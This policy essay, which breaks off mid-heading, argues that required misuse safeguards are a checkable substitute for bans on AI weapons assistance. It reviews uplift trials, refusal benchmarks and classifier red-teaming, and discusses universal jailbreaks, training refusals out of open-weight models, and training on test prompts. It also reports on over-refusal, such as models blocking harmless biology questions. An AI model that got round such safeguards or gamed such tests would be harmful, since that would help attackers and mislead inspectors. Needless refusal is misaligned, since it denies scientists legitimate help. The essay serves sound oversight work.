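# Required Misuse Safeguards as a Checkable Substitute for Bans on AI Weapons Assistance

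## Why a ban on weapons assistance is hard to check, and what a safeguard duty puts in its place

A misuse safeguard is a measure that keeps users of an artificial intelligence (AI) model from getting harmful help from it. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, use safeguards in several fields, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A general-purpose model that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to someone planning an attack. Researchers call the resulting danger uplift, meaning how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other tools, such as a search engine or a textbook, already allow.

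A government that wants to limit uplift can impose an outcome ban, which forbids any AI system from giving anyone uplift towards weapons of mass destruction. Or it can impose a safeguard duty, which requires developers to have and maintain stated protective measures against misuse. (In nuclear law, "safeguards" means the inspections themselves.) The best-known international proposals are outcome bans. They are short and easy to agree with in principle, but an inspector would find it very hard to tell whether anyone had broken one.

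### The proposed bans

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. It came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. The weapons red line would forbid any system to "substantially increase" anybody's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to breach the two international conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons.

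A group from the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on the Future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, later discussed a similar line in *AI red lines*, under the heading "No advising on weapons of mass destruction". They write that AI systems must not help malicious actors develop such weapons, but add that listing a red line does not mean they want it in regulation. The third text comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its sample clause would prohibit deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction or violate the two conventions. The campaign endorses no particular wording and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

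The three clauses differ in ways that would matter to a court. The Beijing scientists set a threshold ("substantially") but mention only design, which is a small part of making a weapon. The council members cover all of development and drop the threshold, but add the condition that the person asking is malicious. The campaign's clause has neither the threshold nor the condition, so read literally, it would cover a system that had explained a page of a chemistry textbook to someone developing a weapon.

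None of these texts is law, and the campaign's timetable has slipped. The organisers asked governments to agree on red lines that would be operational and robustly enforced by the end of 2026. Their planned next steps were more modest. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define the lines in July 2026, and a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open the way to negotiations by the end of the year. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls, but dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* gives May 2027 as the date of the next meeting. In early September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

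Two weeks later, 22 political leaders signed a call for mandatory testing and for a possible new UN institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports from a summit in Barbados that on 23 November, with five weeks of the campaign's year left, Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That would move the target to late 2027, and the framework would cover AI risks in general, with no weapons clause yet proposed.

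### What an inspector would have to find out

Suppose that states did adopt the Beijing wording, and that an inspector had to report whether a developer had kept to it.

The inspector would need a way to measure "substantially". The organisers of the Global Call cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, and under that treaty an international body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but there is no comparable unit for a person's ability to design a weapon, and the obvious measures conflict. If an AI system doubles somebody's chance of success, the change is trivial if they started at one in a million and grave if they started at one in ten. If it saves a trained chemist four months without changing the chance of success, a count of successes would show no uplift.

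The inspector would also need to know who was asking. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both want to know why their cell cultures keep dying, and the correct answer is the same for both. That answer is ordinary help for the researcher, but for the attacker it may be the missing step, or something they could have found in a video. The council members concede that their own red line has this problem. They want a red line to be clear, meaning well-defined and measurable, but they single out advice on weapons of mass destruction as hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An inspector with the full chat log would still lack both, because neither is in the text.

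In most cases the inspector would not have the log. The help is given in private conversations on the developer's servers, among a great many harmless ones, and only the developer can read them. Unlike a weapons test, a paragraph of advice leaves no seismic or chemical traces that other states can detect from outside.

Delay makes a ban even harder to check. Somebody who gets useful help today may need years to act on it, may fail for unrelated reasons, or may lose interest. The absence of attacks is therefore equally consistent with a ban that works and with one under which several people have received forbidden help but not yet used it. If an attack does happen, investigators would have to show that an AI system contributed substantially, and any penalty would come too late for the victims. The council members similarly argue that, for high-stakes uses of AI in general, penalties after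 the event might not be enough and rules that apply before deployment should supplement them.

Some of this vagueness could be reduced with work. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, recommends that experts mark out conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely unacceptable. They would then use case studies to shrink the grey area between the two until little ambiguity is left. This seems feasible for the content of answers. A panel of virologists could sort a thousand sample answers into permitted, forbidden and doubtful, and argue about the doubtful ones. The method helps much less with the parts of the ban that depend on the person, because sorting answers doesn't reveal what a particular reader already knew.

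### Uplift in the laboratory

Researchers have tested whether an AI system provides weapons assistance by giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and counting who succeeded. Although the work was careful and somewhat expensive, an inspector could conclude little from the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots.) Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. For safety, the virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.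 Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to choose. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps before they stopped.

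Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. An inspector who defined "substantially" as a doubling could not have used this trial to determine whether a developer had broken the ban.

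The trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and outside experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had all expected. The researchers later calculated that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. A larger trial would do better, but this one was already the largest of its kind.

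The trial also measured less than a ban would cover. The participants had a working laboratory, whereas an attacker has to set one up and acquire the materials. They were novices, mostly undergraduates, so we can infer little from the result about what a trained biologist could gain. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that more practised users might have got more out of the same models. The models also dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the researchers had to add them partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that chatbots of that generation did not make beginners into capable virologists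 over a summer. For any model released in 2026, somebody would have to run the trial again, and the results would again arrive after the model had been in use for months.

Even developers do not claim to have measured uplift precisely. In the document accompanying its Sonnet 5 model, Anthropic considered the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "limited", and was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. That assessment may well be right, but it is a judgment, and an inspector would have no way to confirm it.

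### From forbidding a result to requiring means

No inspector can certify that a hotel will never burn down, so building codes require alarms, sprinklers and fire doors, and inspectors check those. Similarly, a safeguard duty makes the developer responsible for whether certain protections exist and work, rather than for whether anybody, anywhere, became more able to build a weapon.

The OECD.AI article, which does not represent the OECD's views, takes a position between the two. It wants AI systems to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons "by design", even when a user presses or tries to trick them. A tester can check this by entering requests and reading the responses, without knowing what any attacker did next. The article's example also forbids detailed, actionable help to an "unauthorised user", which presupposes that somebody has checked who the user is. But the demand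 is still absolute, since it covers every request. Once regulators have defined the line, developers would have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross it, and those who could not would have to redesign them.

The paper says that developers of many current systems built on large language models "probably" cannot show that their systems comply with such a ban. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to predict their output across all inputs. People also search deliberately for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, so a low average rate of failure proves little, because an attacker needs only one failure. The paper argues that this is no reason to weaken the requirement. Regulators of nuclear power set the permitted probability of an accident by what the public needs, and they do not relax this limit because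 engineers have yet to design a reactor that meets it.

That is hard to fault as a principle of safety regulation, and it may be the right policy if the danger is great enough. But it would keep most of today's leading models out of service until someone invents a different kind. A government unwilling to go that far would have a rule that no developer could satisfy, and would have to waive it or leave it unenforced. A safeguard duty requires less and can apply to existing models, but an attacker may still get through even when the developer fully complies.

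Advocates of red lines have voiced similar ideas. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The council members suggest that regulators might require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and they recommend built-in safeguards in case that argument is wrong. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a weapons clause from that meeting that first bans an outcome and then adds a means of preventing it, "technical guardrails" that would keep systems from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences usable for such weapons. Many participants also warned that red lines risk becoming purely symbolic without enforceable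 technical verification.

### Four safeguards and three questions

Four kinds of safeguard could satisfy such a duty. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate from the model, score users' messages and the model's answers, and can block exchanges that look dangerous. Know-your-customer checks establish who a user is, and sometimes why they need access, so that vetted users can join a trusted-access tier with fewer restrictions than the public faces. Abuse monitoring and reporting detects patterns across an account that no single message would reveal, and refers serious cases to people who can act on them.

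The list is close to what developers already do. In August 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice by Isabella Duan and colleagues. It describes five practices at three levels. At the level of the model, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model further to refuse harmful requests. At the level of the service through which people use the model, they monitor use and control access. The third level is evaluation before release, which doesn't block anyone by itself but helps developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

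Developers combine these measures because each of them sometimes fails. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this strategy as defence in depth, in which safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring together limit the damage when one of them fails. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, stresses that measures in wider society have to complement developers' safeguards.

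An inspector can ask whether each of these safeguards is in place, in operation, and effective. The answers can differ, and each requires its own evidence. For example, a classifier meant to stop questions about nerve agents is in place if the developer has built it and can show the software and the policy behind it. It is in operation if it runs on the traffic it should cover, which the inspector can learn only from the live service or from trustworthy records of that service. It is effective if it stops people who are trying to get past it, and an inspector can learn this only if someone tries to get past it.

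Hong and colleagues' trial happens to show how much the first two can differ. Their participants used leading commercial models without safety classifiers enabled, for a legitimate purpose and under supervision. An inspector who saw a working classifier at a developer would not learn from it that this arrangement existed, how many similar arrangements there were, or who had them.

Effectiveness is closest to the ban's aim, though it is narrower than uplift. A test can show how many forbidden answers a skilled team obtained in a given number of hours attacking a system, but not how much those answers would have helped a particular attacker. Still, the test concerns only the system, and a second team can repeat it. It takes days or weeks, while an uplift trial takes months, and a regulator could set a pass mark for it.

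### How much now rests on the safeguards

By 2026, at least one leading developer could no longer say that its models were unable to provide dangerous help. It therefore couldn't dismiss gaps in its safeguards as harmless.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a developer's tests of a model, for its new model Mythos 5. It said that without the safeguards that would make it decline or block dangerous requests, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model reached its category CB-1, which covers making existing chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel ones, though it called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The September 2026 system card for the successor, Mythos 5.1, explained that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known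 weapon, while a CB-2 model would in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. Anthropic again judged that its model reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, as the public version with safeguards. According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry organisation, Anthropic had concluded that its existing safeguards against bioweapons queries were no longer enough, and it sent many of Fable 5 users' biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company accepted that many legitimate scientists would therefore get a weaker model's answer.

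Other companies besides Anthropic rely on such measures. An earlier blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that all four companies it compared said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and pointed to safeguards in response. The blogger thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence of robustness, though not a full safety case, while Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. Each company could have answered an outcome ban by simply asserting that its model gave no forbidden help, but an inspector enforcing a safeguard duty could have required DeepMind to supply the description its report left out.

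## Refusal training: what a test of refusals can confirm

Refusal training is the only one of the four safeguards that changes the model itself. A language model first learns to predict text from documents, and at that stage it has not learned to refuse requests. Developers add refusals afterwards, usually by combining several methods described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). They write a policy on which requests the model should answer and which it should refuse, prepare preferred responses to examples of both kinds, and train the model to imitate them. Next, people or other AI systems judge the model's answers to further requests, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also search for requests that the model still handles wrongly and train it on those.

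Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Reflection AI gave a model the company's safety policy and a request, and had it produce several answers with the reasoning behind each. Another model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The company trained Beam on these examples with the policy removed, so that it would have to apply the principles without seeing the text. In each round, the company also generated prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from the latest version, and added them to the next round's examples.

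A further stage used reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Reflection AI then merged this safety-trained version with one trained for coding and other skills, which undid about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in harmless answers. In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

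Refusal training raises the probability of a refusal when a request resembles the training examples, but it doesn't add a rule to the software that blocks a topic. Nobody can list in advance all the resemblances that will make a refusal more likely. Chatbots also usually generate their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the identical request the next time. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, these methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability intact, which is why someone with a copy of an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

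### The cost of refusing too much

A developer could get a perfect score on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions by training it to refuse all biology questions. Researchers call the refusal of legitimate requests over-refusal, and much of the harm falls on scientists, because their questions look most like an attacker's. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company's account of how AI agents handled research tasks, reports that refusals come at "a real cost to legitimate research".

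It is often hard to say which refusals are mistakes. In the tests for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks for AI agents, three Claude models each refused more than half the time when asked to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together. Reflection AI, which ran the same task on its own model, calls this skill foundational to legitimate research but adds that it could help someone prepare genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. A biosecurity official might therefore accept refusals that a molecular biologist would probably count as errors.

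Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, say there is no shared evidence for comparing how models treat legitimate research prompts. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the framing of the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, so a model that refuses all three is not distinguishing dangerous work from harmless work. An inspector who counted only refusals would give that model a perfect score, so any test under a safeguard duty also needs harmless questions.

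### SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that measures both kinds of error. They made it at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts belong to three sets:

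- *Catastrophe Avoidance*: 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse whoever is asking.
- *Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern*: 149 prompts about legitimate research that someone could misuse, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers.
- *Related Biology*: 144 harmless prompts, which a model should always answer. Sixty of them deliberately come close to a dangerous subject.

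The writers varied the length, tone and apparent expertise of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. The team then gave every prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. They recorded a refusal if the service's filters blocked the exchange, or if at least two of three smaller models classified the reply as lacking the substance requested. A substantive answer with warnings still counted as an answer.

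On the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for the public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models scored above 90%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.4%, and Mistral's three models scored around 10%. A model's developer was a poor predictor of its score, since Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal rate, answered only 76.3% of them, and its needless refusals were concentrated among questions close to the boundary.

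A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, made up 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

No open-weight model in the panel refused even half of the dangerous prompts. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B had the highest refusal rate among them, at 47.1%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months, and concludes that strict refusals in closed models offer little practical security if a capable, permissive model is free to download.

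The result for open-weight models is now out of date. Reflection AI ran BioTIER on 13 open-weight models for its November report. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and GPT-oss-120B 61.3%, while the other ten refused 35.9% or less. GPT-oss-120B's score differs by 14 points from its score in the earlier test. A released model's parameters do not change by themselves, so most of that difference probably comes from how the two teams tested. Reflection AI used different settings and a different jury, and one of the three jurors was GPT-oss-120B itself.

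Closed models can change without notice. On 2 July 2026, SecureBio's team repeated the test on four models it had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Scores on the harmless prompts changed by at most about two points, so Google's improvement barely affected ordinary users of Gemini, at least on these questions. Little of the improvement came from refusal training. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from filters in the service around the model, and in July almost all of them did. Someone who looked only at the total would have wrongly credited the model with the change.

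### What a clean result would prove

Suppose that a future model refuses all 249 of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts. If the model answers a fraction p of all such requests, and the test prompts are an independent random sample of them, then the chance that it refuses n prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher p would produce at least one answer in more than 95% of tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 249 refusals the inspector could say with 95% confidence that the model answers no more than about 1.2% of such requests.

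Even at a failure rate of 1.2%, somebody who sent a hundred different requests would still have a 70% chance of getting at least one answer. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the inspector would need to see the model refuse all of about 3,000 prompts, twelve times as many as SecureBio's specialists wrote for this set.

The prompts are not independent, either. They cover 17 themes, and the shared gap shows that a model can fail on nearly a whole theme at once. In the extreme case that a model treats all prompts within a theme alike, the 249 prompts would amount to only 17 observations, and the bound would rise to about 16%. The true bound for a clean test would lie between that figure and the bound for independent prompts. Running each prompt ten times measures how consistently the model refuses that prompt, but adds no information about prompts outside the test.

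The main difficulty, which none of these corrections addresses, is that the bound assumes random prompts, whereas an attacker searches for prompts that the model will answer. Suppose a model answers one in ten thousand of the possible phrasings of a dangerous request. A random test with 249 prompts would miss this flaw about 97.5% of the time, but a person who finds it can keep using it and tell others. More random prompts would tighten the bound on the average failure rate, but they would be little help in estimating how long a determined person would need to search.

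Marshall and colleagues say they did not test jailbreaks and that a model with a high score could still be vulnerable to them. They also did not grade the quality of the answers, so a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts as a failure just as an accurate one does. The score is therefore only an upper limit on the information that a plain request could obtain.

### Who may hold the test prompts

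A developer who has the prompts can train a model to refuse exactly those prompts. The model would then pass, and the inspector would learn nothing about how it responds to other wording. SecureBio does not publish the full set but gives AI developers and verified researchers access on request, and Reflection AI had all 542 prompts when it tested its own model. This arrangement suits a research tool meant to help developers improve, but it would suit an examination poorly. Marshall and colleagues recognise the danger and have kept a hold-out set. If a model does much better on the prompts in circulation than on the hold-out set, its developer has probably trained on the test.

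Secrecy creates a fairness problem because a developer who fails a test on secret prompts cannot check whether they were really dangerous. Experts disagree about that, and Marshall and colleagues concede that classifying prompts involves subjective judgment about where risk begins. Nearly every model answers prompts on one theme, which may be a serious oversight by the whole industry, or SecureBio may draw the line more strictly than the developers do. A company facing a fine would argue that SecureBio was too strict, but it could not make that case without seeing the prompts.

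Secret prompts may also stay secret for only one examination. To test a closed model in service, the inspector has to send the prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer can log all of them. Specialists then have to write replacements.

As a compromise, an outside body could hold the prompts and publish the list of themes with a few samples. It would show a developer the prompts that its model had failed, let independent experts hear any dispute about them, and then retire those prompts. SecureBio (2026) already does related work for governments. The European Commission's AI Office chose it, as part of a consortium, to develop evaluations of biological threats, and it had an earlier contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A regulator would still want to check who funds the outside body. Several AI firms helped fund the development of BioTIER,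 although its funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

### In place, in operation, effective

An inspector can confirm that refusal training is in place. The developer can show the policy, the training examples and the records of the training runs, and the inspector can use direct requests to test whether the training had any effect. The inspector must either know which component produced each refusal or run the test with the filters switched off, because otherwise the refusals could come from a good filter even if the model had hardly any refusal training.

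Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so it affects every request that reaches that version of the model, and the inspector mainly has to confirm that users get that version. The changes between May and July mean that a certificate could be out of date within weeks, but the test is easy to repeat. All of BioTIER, with ten runs of each prompt, takes 5,420 requests, which an inspector could send from ordinary accounts without warning the developer.

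A test of refusals can show that a model's safeguards are ineffective, but it cannot establish that they are effective. A model that answers a third of plainly dangerous requests is not well protected, whatever the sampling error. A model that refuses them all has been shown to resist people who simply ask, which is useful evidence because some would-be attackers will do no more than that. Evidence about attackers who try harder has to come from red teams, which a developer or regulator engages to try to defeat the safeguards. Even for direct requests, there is no accepted pass mark. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. A regulator who set a pass mark would also have to fix the graders and settings, since with a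 mark of 50%, GPT-oss-120B would have failed when SecureBio tested it and passed when Reflection AI did.

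## Input and output classifiers: thresholds, coverage and false alarms

Classifiers work outside the model, on the messages that go in and the answers that come out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system they built at Anthropic. An input classifier scores how likely a user's message is to seek forbidden help, and the service blocks the message if the score exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, the classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer, but it can't take back the words the user has already seen.

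Developers can also respond to a flag by altering the answer, ending the session, passing the exchange to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, alerting the police, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They can keep a log and later check it for patterns the classifier missed. Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to a weaker model, which by August 2026 was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user still gets an answer, so an inspector would have to check the weaker model's safeguards too.

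### From a written list to a trained classifier

The simplest classifier is an ordinary language model told to judge whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up, but running it on every message is slow and expensive, so a large service has good reason to train a specialized model instead.

Sharma and colleagues began with a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the allowed list included explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list included acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team multiplied these examples by translating and rewording them, used another model to generate attacks, and added harmless material from outside contractors. The classifier learned from these labelled examples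 to tell allowed content from forbidden content.

An inspector can read a classifier's constitution and object to an entry in the list, which nobody can do with a model's parameters. But the classifier learns from training examples and only approximates the list, so the inspector would still have to test what it blocks.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold catches more dangerous exchanges but blocks more harmless ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. To reduce both missed dangerous exchanges and false alarms, the developer needs a better classifier.

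Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use.

Anthropic prioritized catching misuse when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that users then complained, posting screenshots in which the safeguards had reacted to questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and unsolved problems in cancer research.

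Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and as a safety margin it also blocks some questions that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. The announcement gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is too vague for an inspector to check.

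Customers complain about false alarms, but a miss may go unnoticed, so commercial pressure mostly favours looser settings. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. An inspector should therefore ask for the threshold's history as well as its current value.

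### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known results in Sharma and colleagues' paper come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, of whom about 183 were active. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unsafeguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product.

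The second system was practical to run, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. It blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model with refusal training alone. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, false alarms rose to about 1.74% of traffic. The paper therefore doesn't show that a system that adds just 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate could withstand thousands of hours of human attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

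### The successor system

The same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made the system harder to defeat but increased compute by 50%, so a check that needs less compute first screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. This first check can raise many false alarms because users don't see them.

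In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. As a language model produces each token, it calculates a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger a flag. If the average is high, the second classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

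final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran this system for a month, from 1 December 2025, on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real exchanges but did not act on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Human testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system.

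The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unsafeguarded model gives.

| System | Added computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
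| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at about 1%, so the computing load is no longer much of an excuse for leaving traffic unchecked. The size of the drop in false alarms depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced a drop of 87% from the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper, but the drop is about a third when measured from the separate classifiers in the table, and two of the other versions flagged less than the final system.

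The gain in strength is less certain. If the final system had been as vulnerable per attempt as the separate classifiers, testers would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

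### Which models and products have classifiers

Developers put different filters on different models. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists real-time classifiers among the measures for models under ASL-3, a stricter level of the company's safety standards, and deals with models under ASL-2 separately. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable.

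OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage sorts by subject. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a fast classifier that determines "whether or not the content is related to biology". Anthropic's probe instead screens for attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's approach should be easier to inspect, because anyone can judge whether a question is about biology and then check whether it reached the second stage.

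Google has published ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but an inspector can't infer from this which classifiers run on Gemini. SecureBio's repeated tests are more informative because they detected the change in Gemini's filters between May and July 2026. A safeguard duty could require each developer to list every model and product, the classifiers that cover it, and the date each classifier went into service.

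### Nine real cases in 100,000 flags

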